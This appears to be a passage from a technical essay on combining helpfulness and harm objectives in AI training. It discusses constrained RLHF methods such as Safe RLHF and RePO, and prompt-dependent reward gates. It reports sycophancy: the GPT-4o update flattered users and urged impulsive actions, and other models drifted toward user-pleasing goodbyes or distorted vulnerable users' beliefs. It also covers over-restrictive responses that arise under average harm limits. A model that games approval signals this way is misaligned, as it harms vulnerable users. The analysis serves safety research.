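OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Friday 25 April 2025. By Sunday the company had seen that the updated model was flattering users, validating their doubts, fuelling their anger and urging impulsive actions, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

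OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) gives the fullest explanation. The update had added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In a weighted sum, a new term can outweigh an existing one even if the existing term's weight is unchanged.

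The update had passed its aggregate tests. Offline evaluations generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the new version in A/B tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy and gave more weight to the positive results. The A/B tests measured thumbs ratings, preferences between responses and usage, so they relied partly on the same kind of signal as the new reward. A flaw in that signal would have made the model look better on both the reward and the tests. In an earlier statement, which 9to5Mac quoted, the company said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

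The episode is good evidence that average approval can mislead a developer. But OpenAI did not report how many people the update harmed or who they were, so it is only weak evidence about whether the harm was concentrated.

A live experiment at Meta shows more directly how the weight on user approval changes a model. Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, trained three versions of a Llama model with a weight of 0.7 on helpfulness and 0.3 on safety. They added a third reward, the predicted chance that a user would react with a heart, weighted at 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts, so the training was a weighted mix of three tasks rather than a weighted sum of three rewards on every prompt. Each version then answered at least a million prompts from real users.

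| Weight on heart reactions | Change in heart reactions | Change in helpfulness score | Responses containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | – | 0.72% |
| 0.1 | +9.7% | −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | −16% | 2.8% |

Safety scores also fell. The model said goodbye more often because users tend to leave hearts at the end of a conversation, and it sometimes kept saying goodbye to people who were still talking. Heart reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and companionship. Only about one message in 1,000 received a heart, so a small and unrepresentative share of messages determined what the third reward favoured. Han and colleagues did not measure whether anyone was worse off as a result.

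### From percentages to people

OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (October 2025) estimates how many ChatGPT users show signs of a mental health crisis. ChatGPT had more than 800 million weekly users that month. The Australian Psychological Society's *ChatGPT sees one million users in mental distress* uses that figure to calculate the first two numbers of people below, and the third is calculated the same way.

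| Possible sign | Share of weekly users | Number of people | Share of messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or mania | 0.07% | 560,000 | 0.01% |
| Suicidal planning or intent | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.05% |
| Heightened emotional attachment to ChatGPT | 0.15% | 1.2 million | 0.03% |

We can't add up the rows, because one person can show several signs. The message figure for suicide also includes implicit signs, while the user figure counts only explicit ones. Above all, these rates measure how often people are in difficulty, not how often the model harms them, and many of these people would have been in crisis without it.

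The figures do show how little such users count in an average over messages. On more than 1,000 deliberately difficult mental health conversations, an earlier version of GPT-5 behaved as OpenAI wanted 27% of the time and the updated version 92%. Real traffic is easier, but if those rates applied to every message with signs of psychosis or mania, the improvement of 65 percentage points would raise the average over all messages by 0.0065 percentage points, too little for a developer who tracked only that average to notice.

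Rarity also makes the estimates less reliable, as OpenAI acknowledges. Suppose a classifier catches 90% of users who show signs of psychosis or mania and wrongly flags 0.1% of everyone else. If 0.07% of users actually show these signs, the classifier flags 0.16% of users, and about six in ten of those flags are false alarms.

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) used an automated, privacy-preserving tool to search 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot, for those that could distort a user's beliefs, value judgements or actions, for example by agreeing with a user who believed they were the victim of a conspiracy. The most common severe form, distortion of beliefs about reality, occurred in fewer than one conversation in 1,000. About one in 300 showed signs that the user was severely vulnerable. The risk was concentrated in personal subjects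 such as relationships and health, so an average over all conversations, many of them technical, understates it for people who seek personal advice.

Users gave a thumbs-up to moderately or severely risky conversations more often than to the average conversation. This supports the therapy simulation's assumption that some people reward responses that may be bad for them. Sharma and colleagues note that the higher rate could also reflect a lasting wish to defer to the chatbot. In most cases they measured the potential for harm rather than actual harm, because a transcript rarely includes what the user did next.

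### One correct answer or every answer correct

Reliability tests avoid the problem of interpreting approval, because each question has a right answer. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) has 544 prompts that people find easy, such as counting the coffee mugs without steam in a picture. The prompts come in families of four close variants. On a single try, the five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% of prompts correctly. When they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants, those five passed an average of 85.8% of families. GPT-6.2 Astra had the best result, 92.4% (Rojas, *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, 2026).

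These scores overstate how often models fail on easy questions in general, because Kelly and colleagues built each family from a question that at least one of five earlier models had gotten wrong in four tries. The gap between the two measures is more informative than the level of either.

How far a score falls under the stricter measure depends on how the errors are distributed. If a model is right 97% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets four answers in a row right 89% of the time and sixteen in a row 61% of the time. If it instead always fails on the same 3% of questions and never on the others, its score stays at 97% however many answers in a row are required. The same average can therefore mean that everyone occasionally gets a bad answer or that a few people get one every time they ask.

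Both patterns appear in *EarthRecord* (2026), which tested how well models interpret satellite records by asking 226 questions three times each. Claude Opus 5.5 was right all three times on 193 questions, right once or twice on 13, and wrong every time on 20. Those 20 questions account for 60 of its 76 wrong answers. Someone who asked one of them again would seldom have got a right answer. GPT-6 Luna, a much weaker model on this test, was right once or twice on 100 questions. Both patterns lower consistency scores, so a developer who wants to find the people a model always fails has to look at the results for each question.

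### How testers miss rare failures

If a model fails each independent test with probability p, the chance that n tests reveal no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ.

| Failure rate | Missed in 100 tests | Missed in 1,000 tests | Missed in 10,000 tests | Tests for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 13% | Under 0.01% | Under 0.01% | About 150 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 37% | Under 0.01% | About 3,000 |
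| 0.01% | 99% | 90% | 37% | About 30,000 |

The last column is roughly 3/p. If the grader recognises only half the failures, testers need twice as many tests. A failure rate of 0.01% would still mean about 100 failures per million prompts.

The calculation assumes that the tests resemble real use. A model that harms only gameable users could fail in 2% of real conversations but on no benchmark prompts if the benchmark lacks the cues that trigger the behaviour. Then p is zero on the benchmark, and no number of tests will expose the failure. Williams and colleagues say of their own models that testers may need prompts like the ones used in training, which outsiders don't have.

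Comparing two versions requires even more data than finding a single failure. Heart reactions were so rare that, even with a million prompts for each version, Han and colleagues could only just distinguish a 9.7% increase from chance (p = 0.034). An A/B test of the same size could easily miss a 10% increase in a harm that affects one response in 1,000, even if every affected user reported it.

Testers can learn more from a small sample by estimating how close each prompt came to failing. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, call the probability that a prompt produces a given harmful output its elicitation probability. If prompt i has probability pᵢ, the chance of at least one harmful output across n prompts is 1 − (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)…(1 − pₙ). Most of that risk often comes from the few prompts with the highest probabilities, which a small test set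 is unlikely to include.

Jones and colleagues found that these extreme values grow in a regular way. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that only one prompt in n exceeds. −log Q(n) roughly follows a power law in n, so it shrinks by a constant factor each time n grows tenfold. Suppose one prompt in 100 exceeds an elicitation probability of one in a million, and one in 1,000 exceeds one in 10,000. In base 10, −log Q has fallen from 6 to 4, a factor of two-thirds. Two more tenfold increases in n bring it to 2.67 and then 1.78, so the worst prompt in 100,000 should have an elicitation probability of about 1.7%. A tester who sampled one answer to each of 1,000 prompts would probably have seen nothing wrong.

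The tests used requests for dangerous chemical and biological information, with Claude models from 2024. Of the forecasts from 900 prompts to 90,000, 86% were within a factor of ten of the true risk. Across all test sizes, the method underestimated the risk of the worst prompt 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. The forecasts depend on only the ten highest probabilities in the test set, so an unusual sample can make them inaccurate.

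*Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (2026) reports a similar success with 7,725 queries, using 30% of them to predict the worst-case risk on the rest. In both studies, the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source. Neither method can predict harm to a group of users whose prompts are missing from the test set.

### Averaging or faulty feedback?

In the therapy simulation, nobody gains from the harm to gameable users, because the other 98% get the same good advice whether or not that harm occurs. Policy Q, by contrast, gave most users slightly better responses while harming a few. Suppose that honest advice is worth 1 to every user and that encouragement is worth −10 to a gameable user, whatever rating that user gives.

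| Policy | Average rating | Lowest rating | Average welfare | Lowest welfare |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Honest advice for everyone | 0.96 | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| Encouragement for the gameable 2% | 1 | 1 | 0.78 | −10 |

A developer who maximises the average rating picks the second policy. So does one who maximises the lowest rating, because only the gameable users are unhappy under the first policy. With accurate measures of welfare, a developer who maximised even the plain average would pick the first. The problem here is the ratings, and a rule that protects whoever gives the lowest ratings would not have protected the gameable users.

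The filtering experiments only partly fit this diagnosis. They tried to correct the feedback without changing the training method, which reduced the harm in some settings and changed its form in another. But the filter was a fallible language model, so the experiments can't show what accurate feedback would have achieved.

Averaging is more to blame when the scores are accurate. Kelly and colleagues' single-try scores hide inconsistency even though every answer can be checked, but that is a problem with measurement, and the models might be just as inconsistent if developers had trained them on another criterion. Constrained training tests the role of averaging more directly, because a limit on average harm lets safe responses offset unsafe ones. The GPT-4o update may have involved both inaccurate scores and averaging, if some users really were better off with a more agreeable model while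 others were harmed.

To separate the two causes, researchers would need a measure of each user's welfare that doesn't depend on ratings. They could then train models on ratings and on welfare, using both an average and a criterion that favours the worst-off for each. If a model trained on average welfare still harmed a minority, the averaging would be responsible. None of these studies includes that comparison.

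## Limits on average harm and limits on every prompt

A developer who uses a fixed-weight sum must decide in advance how much harm a given gain in helpfulness is worth. It may be easier to set a limit on harm and make the model as helpful as possible within it. The limit can apply to the average harm over all prompts or to the harm from each response. Using an average limit is equivalent to using a fixed-weight sum, but a per-prompt limit can lead to policies that no fixed weights would produce.

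### Safe RLHF

In *Safe RLHF*, Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023) developed the method that most later work builds on. Their annotators labelled a response safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also compared responses to the same prompt, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. They agreed with each other more often on these separate questions (69.00% for helpfulness and 66.53% for safety) than on a single overall preference (61.65%).

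The helpfulness comparisons train an ordinary reward model. The harmlessness data train a cost model C(x, y), whose loss for a pair in which y₁ is the more harmful response is

−log σ(C(x, y₁) − C(x, y₂)) − log σ(s₁C(x, y₁)) − log σ(s₂C(x, y₂)),

where s is +1 for a response labelled harmful and −1 for one labelled safe. The first term is the usual Bradley–Terry loss. The other two push harmful responses above zero and safe ones below it, so zero marks the boundary between them. The labels therefore help to fix the prompt offset, because a shift that moved safe responses above zero would no longer fit them.

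Dai and colleagues wanted to maximise mean reward while keeping the cost C(x, y) ≤ 0 for every prompt x and every response y the model might give. They judged this too hard to guarantee with reinforcement learning, so they limited the mean cost instead. *Provably Convergent Primal-Dual DPO for Constrained LLM Alignment* (Du, Kong and Srikant, 2025) makes the same substitution for the same reason.

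Training enforces the limit with a multiplier λ. It alternates between improving the policy on the combined score r − λC and adjusting λ, which rises when the mean cost is above the limit and falls when it is below. Dai and colleagues ran three rounds of this on Alpaca-7B, a small open model, and collected new labels in each round. On their evaluation prompts, the share of responses that annotators judged harmful fell from 53.08% to 2.45%, although the average limit did not guarantee a rate that low. Human evaluators also found the final model more helpful.

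### Why an average limit sets one price

Let v(π) be the list of policy π's average scores, one for each objective. A developer can choose at random between two policies for each prompt, using π₁ with probability q and π₂ otherwise. The average scores for this mixture are qv(π₁) + (1 − q)v(π₂). The set of achievable lists is therefore convex, meaning it contains the line segment between any two of its points.

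Suppose the developer maximises some smooth, increasing, concave function W of these averages, and that v* is the best achievable list.

1. Let v be any other achievable list. By convexity, the developer can also achieve every point on the line from v* to v.
2. A small step along that line can't increase W, because v* is already the best. So Σᵢ wᵢ(vᵢ − vᵢ*) ≤ 0, where wᵢ is the rate at which W increases with the i-th average at v*.
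3. Rearranging gives Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ ≤ Σᵢ wᵢvᵢ*. The list v* therefore also maximises a fixed-weight sum, with weights wᵢ.

For example, suppose a policy with average helpfulness h can have an average harmlessness s of at most 1 − h², and W is log h + log s. The policy that maximises W has h ≈ 0.58 and s ≈ 0.67. The weights are 1/h ≈ 1.73 and 1/s = 1.5, and maximising 1.73h + 1.5s selects the same policy.

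The result covers every ex ante criterion that is a concave function of the objectives' averages. Such a criterion may strongly favor balance, but the policy that maximizes it also maximizes some fixed-weight sum of those averages. The developer usually can't write down the weights beforehand, because they depend on the optimum.

An average limit fits the pattern if we treat every list that breaks it as infinitely bad. Such a function isn't smooth, so the weights can't come from its slopes, but a theorem about separating convex sets supplies them, provided that some policy is strictly inside the limit. The drift penalty doesn't change the conclusion either. Liu, Zheng and Sun (2024) show in *Enhancing LLM Safety via Constrained Direct Preference Optimization* that for a given λ the best policy has the same form as under the standard objective, with r − λC as the score, and that with the right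 λ this policy solves the constrained problem. λ is the amount of reward that offsets one unit of cost, and it is the same for every prompt.

A single fixed weight λ is enough in theory, but it has to be the right one. *One-Shot Safety Alignment for Large Language Models via Optimal Dualization* (2024) points out that an arbitrary λ need not lead to the constrained optimum, and calculates the best value before training the policy. Dai and colleagues tried seven fixed values between 0.01 and 100, and none did as well as their adjustable λ. This result is consistent with the theorem, because they tested nothing between 0.5 and 1, 1 and 2, or 2 and 5, and a λ that changes during training can lead a real network to a different final policy.

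### When policies tie

The theorem guarantees that the constrained optimum is among the policies that maximise the weighted sum, but other policies may tie with it. In Diamond's example, the fair coin maximises the equally weighted sum, but so does giving the good to A outright.

Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, show that when policies tie, the weights can fail to identify one that meets the requirements. Their agent must spend at least a third of its time in each of two regions and as much of the rest as possible at a third location. If the weight on either region is too high, the agent stays in one region forever. If both weights are too low, it spends half its time at the third location and can't meet both requirements. At the one remaining pair of weights, every policy has the same total reward, including those that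 break the requirements. The authors therefore keep adjusting the weights while the agent operates, so that it switches between policies and meets the requirements over time.

In the ideal case, a language model's drift penalty removes this difficulty because each λ then has exactly one best policy. Without the penalty, ties can return. Real networks have a separate problem, because a mixture of two networks may not match any single network of the same size. A developer could still keep both networks and choose between them at random for each prompt.

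### How safe responses offset unsafe ones

Peng and colleagues give an example in which a model's responses to two prompts have harm scores of −10 and +5. The mean is −2.5, so the model meets a limit of zero on the mean, even though the second response is unsafe. They call this safety compensation.

Extending the example shows why training might produce such a result. Suppose the two prompts are equally common. On the first, the model can give an ordinary safe answer (reward 2, cost −4) or a very cautious one (reward 1.5, cost −10). On the second, it can give an unsafe answer (reward 3, cost +5) or a refusal (reward 0, cost −1).

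| Policy | Costs | Mean reward | Mean cost | Mean of max(C, 0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, unsafe | −4, +5 | 2.5 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| Cautious, unsafe | −10, +5 | 2.25 | −2.5 | 2.5 |
| Ordinary, refusal | −4, −1 | 1 | −2.5 | 0 |
| Cautious, refusal | −10, −1 | 0.75 | −5.5 | 0 |

The first policy is the most helpful but exceeds the limit on average harm. The model loses the least reward if it meets the limit by becoming more cautious on the first prompt, where it was already safe. This lowers the harm score by 6 and reward by only 0.5, while refusing on the second prompt lowers the harm score by the same amount but reward by 3. An average limit therefore leaves the unsafe answer in place and makes a safe one less helpful. If the developer can randomise, using the cautious answer one time in six is enough to meet the limit.

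No value of λ selects the third policy, which is the best one with no unsafe response. The model gives the cautious answer on the first prompt once λ exceeds 0.083, but refuses on the second only once λ exceeds 0.5. Any λ high enough to produce the refusal therefore also makes the model needlessly cautious on the first prompt. Peng and colleagues describe this problem in the abstract of their conference version, where they say that some responses become overly restrictive while others remain unsafe.

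Whether a model meets the average limit also depends on the mix of prompts. With costs of −10 and +5, a model passes as long as the unsafe kind makes up no more than two-thirds of the prompts. In the thousand-prompt example, if we treat the negative of each score as a cost, policy Q has a mean cost of −0.8115. Its ten bad responses would each need a cost above 84.15 before Q failed.

Real models can meet a limit on average harm in the same way. Liu and colleagues trained two versions of Llama-2-7B with different penalties for harm and sampled five responses to each of 2,000 prompts.

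| Price λ | Mean reward | Mean cost | Spread of costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.90 | −9.47 | ±12.41 |
| 0.4 | 4.26 | −0.58 | ±16.70 |

They considered the second version optimal because it had the higher reward and its mean cost was still below zero. They did not report how many responses were unsafe. But if the spread is a standard deviation and the costs follow a normal distribution, about 22% of the first version's responses had positive costs, as did about 49% of the second's.

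Part of the problem is the cost model's scale for harm. The label terms in its loss treat σ(C) as the probability that an annotator would call a response harmful, so a cost of −4 means a probability of 1.8%, and −10 means less than 0.01%. The cautious answer lowers this probability by less than two percentage points, but on the cost scale that reduction outweighs a response with a cost of +5, which is 99% likely to be harmful. The second and third policies in the example have equal mean costs, but their average probabilities of harm are about 50% and 14%.

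### Rectified Policy Optimization

Peng and colleagues return to the limit on every response. Their method, Rectified Policy Optimization (RePO), replaces each cost with max(C, 0), which is zero for a safe response and equal to C for an unsafe one. The objective is to maximise the average of

r(x, y) − λ · max(C(x, y), 0),

minus the usual drift penalty. The mean of max(C, 0) is zero only if the model never gives an unsafe response. If λ could rise without bound, any violation would eventually cost more than it gained, and Peng and colleagues prove that this version of the problem is equivalent to the strict limit.

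Each training step has four parts.

1. The model responds to a batch of prompts, and the reward and cost models score each response.
2. The algorithm separates the safe responses (C ≤ 0) from the unsafe ones.
3. For safe responses, the update aims only to increase reward. For unsafe responses, it aims to increase (reward − λ · cost)/(1 + λ).
4. λ increases in proportion to the batch's mean of max(C, 0), up to a cap.

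The split is necessary because the reinforcement learning algorithm evaluates a response by the difference between its cost and the expected cost for that prompt. A response can be less harmful than expected and still be unsafe, so the algorithm can't apply max(·, 0) to that difference.

In Safe RLHF, λ can fall again when the mean cost is below the limit, but in RePO it never falls, because the mean of max(C, 0) can't be negative. For the same reason, no policy can be strictly inside the limit, so the argument for a finite λ no longer applies. Peng and colleagues capped λ at 15 for Alpaca-7B and 80 for Llama-3.2-3B.

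Dividing by 1 + λ makes the penalty on costs smaller in the practical algorithm than the objective suggests. At λ = 15, an unsafe response's reward has a weight of 1/16 and its cost has a weight of 15/16. As λ grows, the model gets almost no credit for the helpfulness of unsafe responses, but the weight on their costs never exceeds 1.

### Results on two small models

Peng and colleagues compared RePO with Safe RLHF and with SACPO, which applies direct preference optimization to the two objectives one after the other. The fourth column below gives the share of responses with a cost of zero or less. For the last column, GPT-4o scored responses to a different set of prompts, mostly from tests of physical safety, hate speech, controversial topics and malicious requests.

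| Model and method | Change in mean reward | Mean cost | Safe (cost model) | Safe (GPT-4o) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alpaca-7B, before training | – | 6.24 | 43.99% | 23.74% |
| Safe RLHF | −0.71 | −12.50 | 90.58% | 51.16% |
| SACPO | −0.19 | −8.32 | 80.72% | 59.50% |
| RePO | +1.01 | −13.85 | 96.08% | 72.03% |
| Llama-3.2-3B, before training | – | 7.51 | 41.59% | 21.98% |
| Safe RLHF | −1.20 | −6.92 | 76.74% | 45.91% |
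| SACPO | +2.90 | 4.12 | 53.73% | 24.95% |
| RePO | +0.16 | −12.43 | 91.46% | 68.60% |

RePO produced the largest share of safe responses on both models and by both measures, with no loss of mean reward. The first measure uses the cost model released with Safe RLHF, which also supplied the training signal, so it favours any method that exploits that model's mistakes. GPT-4o's scores are more independent and reverse the order of the other two methods on Alpaca-7B.

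The table does not isolate the effect of limiting every response, because RePO also achieved a lower mean cost. Safe RLHF on Alpaca-7B and RePO on Llama-3.2-3B had almost the same mean cost (−12.50 and −12.43) and almost the same share of safe responses (90.58% and 91.46%). These are different models, so the match may be a coincidence, but a stricter average limit might have achieved much of the improvement. Peng and colleagues treat the comparison with Safe RLHF as a test of the rectification alone, but on Llama-3.2-3B they also used a learning rate 2.5 times as high for RePO. They kept λ at 1 or above for both methods, so the Safe RLHF run continued to penalise cost even when the mean cost was well below zero.

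Their training curves are better evidence of safety compensation. In one experiment, run with five random seeds, Alpaca-7B started with a mean cost below zero on the training prompts, although nearly half of its responses were unsafe. Because this mean already satisfied Safe RLHF's constraint, the method put little pressure on the model to become safer. At the end of training, about a third of the responses in each batch were still unsafe, compared with a few under RePO.

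### An ex post penalty

RePO's objective applies a non-linear function to the scores of each response and then averages the results, so it is an ex post criterion with the response as its unit of evaluation. For a fixed λ, it is an expected utility, so it satisfies the independence axiom and no random mixture of two policies can be better than both.

The rectified penalty violates the ex ante Pareto principle for the objectives' averages. In the two-prompt example, the cautious, unsafe policy has the same mean cost as the ordinary policy with a refusal and a higher mean reward, so anyone who looked only at the averages would prefer it. With the rectified penalty, the cautious, unsafe policy scores 2.25 − 2.5λ and the ordinary policy with a refusal scores 1, so the policy with a refusal ranks higher for any λ above 0.5. It also ranks above the ordinary, unsafe policy once λ exceeds 0.6.

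The conflict disappears if we measure harmlessness by −max(C, 0) instead of −C. RePO then maximises a fixed-weight sum of reward and the new measure, and Harsanyi's premises hold again. This is like Kinney's approach of adding a measure when the existing ones miss something important. Which measure is better depends on whether a cost of −10 is better than −4. If the lower cost only reflects more confidence that the response is harmless, the developer loses little by ignoring the difference. But if the lower-cost response also warns the user about a danger, the new measure omits a real benefit.

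At any finite λ, a large enough gain in reward can still outweigh the penalty for a violation. With λ = 15, an unsafe response with a cost of 0.1 is penalized by 1.5, so it still scores higher than a safe response whose reward is 2 lower. The drift penalty also keeps some probability on unsafe responses that score lower than safe ones. Suppose the starting model gives each answer to the second prompt in the example half the time, λ is 1 and β is 0.5. The best policy then gives the unsafe answer about 1.8% of the time.

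Above zero, the penalty is proportional to cost, so one response with a cost of 50 counts the same as ten with a cost of 5 each. The penalty is calculated per response, so it also makes no difference who receives them. A developer who wants severe harms to count more than proportionally needs a penalty that grows faster than cost, or a criterion such as CVaR. Protecting individual users requires measuring cost per user instead of per response.

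### Are strict limits brittle?

Pandit, Ganguly and colleagues (2025), in *Certifiable Safe RLHF*, argue against applying a harm limit to every response. The developer would have to control the worst possible response, which they say leads to "brittle max-violation optimization". A single extreme score could determine the result, even if it came from an error in the cost model.

Their own examples show how such errors arise. A novelist asks how a character could pick a lock, and the model replies that this isn't realistic without a lockpick and that the character should call a locksmith or wait. The Safe RLHF cost model rates this reply unsafe. It also rates a refusal to help steal government data as unsafe, apparently because the refusal contains words such as "dangerous" and "unethical". A strict limit would prevent a model from giving even that refusal, while one such mistake has little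 effect under an average limit.

Pandit and colleagues attribute some errors to the comparisons in the cost model's loss. When annotators compare two safe responses, the loss pushes the cost of the slightly riskier one upwards, perhaps above zero. Five responses yield ten comparisons but only five safety labels, so they argue that the comparisons can outweigh the labels. The comparisons need not cause errors, though, because they concern only the gaps between scores. A flexible model can rank safe responses while keeping all of them below zero, and the loss that Dai and colleagues give includes two label terms for every comparison. Still, their cost model trained on data from all three rounds classified only 85.83% of test responses correctly.

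Such errors matter more for a per-prompt limit than for an average limit. If the offset for one prompt is wrong by 4, the per-prompt limit forbids or permits the wrong responses to that prompt. An average limit depends only on the mean offset, so errors in opposite directions on different prompts can cancel.

The objection is weaker against RePO than against a literal limit on every prompt, because RePO averages the violations instead of minimising the largest one. A false alarm makes one harmless response less likely but doesn't determine the whole policy. Because of this averaging, RePO also can't guarantee that every response is safe.

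An ordinary language model can't literally guarantee that every response will be safe, because it gives every sequence of words some probability. In theory, a developer could get the best policy under a strict limit by taking the best policy without one, setting the probability of every unsafe response to zero and rescaling the rest. This works only if the starting model gives some probability to at least one safe response to each prompt. SafeDPO, by Kim, Kim and colleagues at LG AI Research, starts from the original safety objective and derives a closed-form optimal policy. Du and colleagues describe the method as reversing any comparison in which annotators preferred an unsafe response to a safe one, then applying direct preference optimization. It therefore aims to prevent harm in individual cases, but the trained network only approximates the ideal policy. Du and colleagues report much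 better results with their own method, which limits average harm.

### Other ways to enforce a limit

Pandit and colleagues replace the adjustable multiplier with a fixed penalty, λ · max(mean cost − d, 0), where d is the limit. This looks like RePO's penalty but limits the average cost, because they average the costs before applying the maximum. For costs of −10 and +5 and a limit of zero, their penalty is λ · max(−2.5, 0) = 0, whereas RePO's is 2.5λ. They prove that the mean cost exceeds the limit by at most ε if λ is at least R/ε, where R is the largest possible reward. If rewards range from 0 to 10, for example, λ = 100 keeps the excess to 0.1 or less, because a larger excess would incur a penalty of more than 10, and breaking the limit can't gain more than 10 in reward. In practice they use a moderate λ, without calculating R.

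Their average limit allows less compensation than Safe RLHF's, because their cost model scores each response between 0 and 1. If the limit is 0.1, at most 20% of responses can score 0.5 or more, since a larger share would push the mean above the limit. A safe response can't score below zero, so it can't offset an unsafe one the way a cost of −10 can. The limit still doesn't restrict which prompts or users receive the unsafe responses.

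A developer may also want assurance that a limit holds beyond the prompts used in training. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, train a model under a deliberately pessimistic version of the limit, then test it on separate prompts. They release it only if

mean cost + t · s/√m

is within the limit, where s is the standard deviation of the costs, m is the number of test responses and t depends on the chosen confidence level. Otherwise the algorithm returns no model. The aim is to keep the probability of releasing a model that breaks the limit below a chosen δ, such as 5%.

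This guarantee also limits average cost. The spread of costs matters only because it makes the mean uncertain, and its effect shrinks as the test grows. At 95% confidence, a model with the mean of −0.58 and spread of 16.70 that Liu and colleagues measured would narrowly fail a test with 2,000 independent responses, where the upper bound is 0.03. With 10,000 responses and the same mean and spread, the bound is −0.31 and the model would pass, although the same share of its responses would be unsafe. Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues also train their cost model on comparisons alone, without safe and unsafe labels, so the training data don't determine what an average cost of zero means.

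Developers can also apply a limit without retraining the model. In *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation*, Chittepu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) use a small calibration set of prompts to find the λ at which the mean cost meets the limit. A simple search is enough because raising λ never increases the mean cost. The system then generates several responses to each new prompt and picks the one with the highest r − λC. This again limits only the average cost, so the system can still pick an unsafe response. With λ = 0.4, for example, a response with reward 3 and cost 1 scores 2.6 and is chosen over a safe one with reward 2 and cost −1, which scores 2.4. The correct λ may also change if users send different kinds of prompts from those in the calibration set. A developer who wanted to limit the cost of every response could discard all candidates with a positive cost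 before choosing, and refuse to answer if none remained.

An intermediate option is to limit the mean harm separately for each prompt. The argument for a single multiplier then applies to one prompt at a time, so each prompt gets its own multiplier, λ(x). In the two-prompt example, a multiplier of zero produces the ordinary answer on the first prompt, and any multiplier above 0.5 produces the refusal on the second. No single multiplier could select both.

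## Weights and gates that depend on the prompt

Giving each prompt its own multiplier lets the exchange rate between helpfulness and harm change with the request. A developer may want this even without a limit on harm, because what makes a response good depends on what the user asked. Safety matters a great deal in an answer about combining medicines and hardly at all in one about prime numbers. With prompt-dependent weights, the score of a response is

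Σᵢ wᵢ(x) rᵢ(x, y),

and the component that reads the prompt and sets the weights is a gate.

### How ArmoRM sets its weights

Much of the later work on gates builds on ArmoRM, a reward model that Wang, Xiong and colleagues (2024) introduced in *Interpretable Preferences via Multi-Objective Reward Modeling and Mixture-of-Experts*. They considered fixed weights too rigid, so they built an alternative in three steps.

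1. On top of a frozen Llama-3 8B model, they trained a linear layer to predict a response's ratings on 19 objectives, including helpfulness, correctness and verbosity. The training data were absolute ratings, such as scores from 1 to 5, instead of comparisons.
2. Most of these ratings rise with verbosity, and non-negative weights can't cancel that. They therefore subtracted a multiple of the verbosity score from each objective, chosen so that the result was uncorrelated with verbosity across a reference dataset.
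3. They added the gate, a small neural network whose only input is the language model's internal representation of the prompt. Its outputs are non-negative and sum to one. They trained the gate on pairs of responses with the Bradley–Terry loss, and kept everything else fixed apart from one overall scaling factor.

The gate learns its weights from labellers' choices between responses, without being given the correct weights. If labellers usually pick the safer of two answers about medicines, a larger weight on safety fits their choices better. With weights of 0.2 on helpfulness and 0.8 on safety, a response that scores 1 on helpfulness and 0 on safety gets a total of 0.2. On a maths question with the weights reversed, the same scores give a total of 0.8. Because the gate doesn't receive the response as input, the weights are the same for every response to a given prompt.

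### Gains over fixed weights

ArmoRM scored 89.0 on RewardBench, a test of how often a reward model prefers the better of two responses, while the Bradley–Terry model that supplied its backbone scored 83.6. But ArmoRM also used absolute ratings and a correction for length, and the comparison doesn't include a version with the same 19 objectives and fixed weights. *Quantile Regression for Distributional Reward Models in RLHF* (Dorka, 2024) kept this kind of gate but predicted a distribution for each score instead of a single value. That raised the result from 90.8 to 91.2 on a slightly different average of the same benchmark, but because both versions used a gate, this comparison tests only the use of distributions.

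A gate can also select a single reward model. In *DMoERM*, Quan (2024) found that small reward models trained on three kinds of task were less accurate on each task than models trained on that task alone. Accuracy on role-play fell from 56.7% to 52.0%, and accuracy on the other two tasks fell by similar amounts. Quan's system therefore sorts each prompt into one of five categories and passes it to that category's reward model. It agreed with human preferences more often than any alternative, but the version without this sorting came second, so the gate accounts for only part of the improvement.

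*Mix- and MoE-DPO*, by Bohne, Polak and colleagues (2025), added gates to direct preference optimization. They trained GPT-2, a small model from 2019, to write positive reviews of films and books. The model had two output layers, and a gate mixed them according to the prompt. Before the main training, the gate classified prompts as film or book correctly about 65% of the time.

| Method | Positive sentiment, films | Positive sentiment, books |
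|---|---|---|
| Ordinary direct preference optimization | 0.603 | 0.648 |
| Gate frozen at its starting accuracy | 0.638 | 0.709 |
| Gate trained further | 0.639 | 0.734 |

A better gate improved results for books but made no difference for films. The test did not include a mixture with fixed weights, which might also have done well. In a separate experiment on film reviews, Bohne and colleagues combined three output layers using the same weights for every prompt, and even this fixed mixture beat the ordinary method on two of three objectives.

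In *Interpretability Is Not Just a Tax*, Wang, Mu and colleagues (2026) compared mixtures of five scoring functions, called experts, trained on preferences from Reddit. They measured how evenly the gate spread its weights using entropy, which is 1 when the weights are equal and 0 when one expert gets all the weight. The comparison included *MiCRo* (2025), a method that encourages even weights during training.

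| Reward model | Entropy of the weights | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Single scoring function | – | 70.71% |
| Ordinary gate | 0.996 | 72.88% |
| MiCRo | 1.000 | 72.64% |
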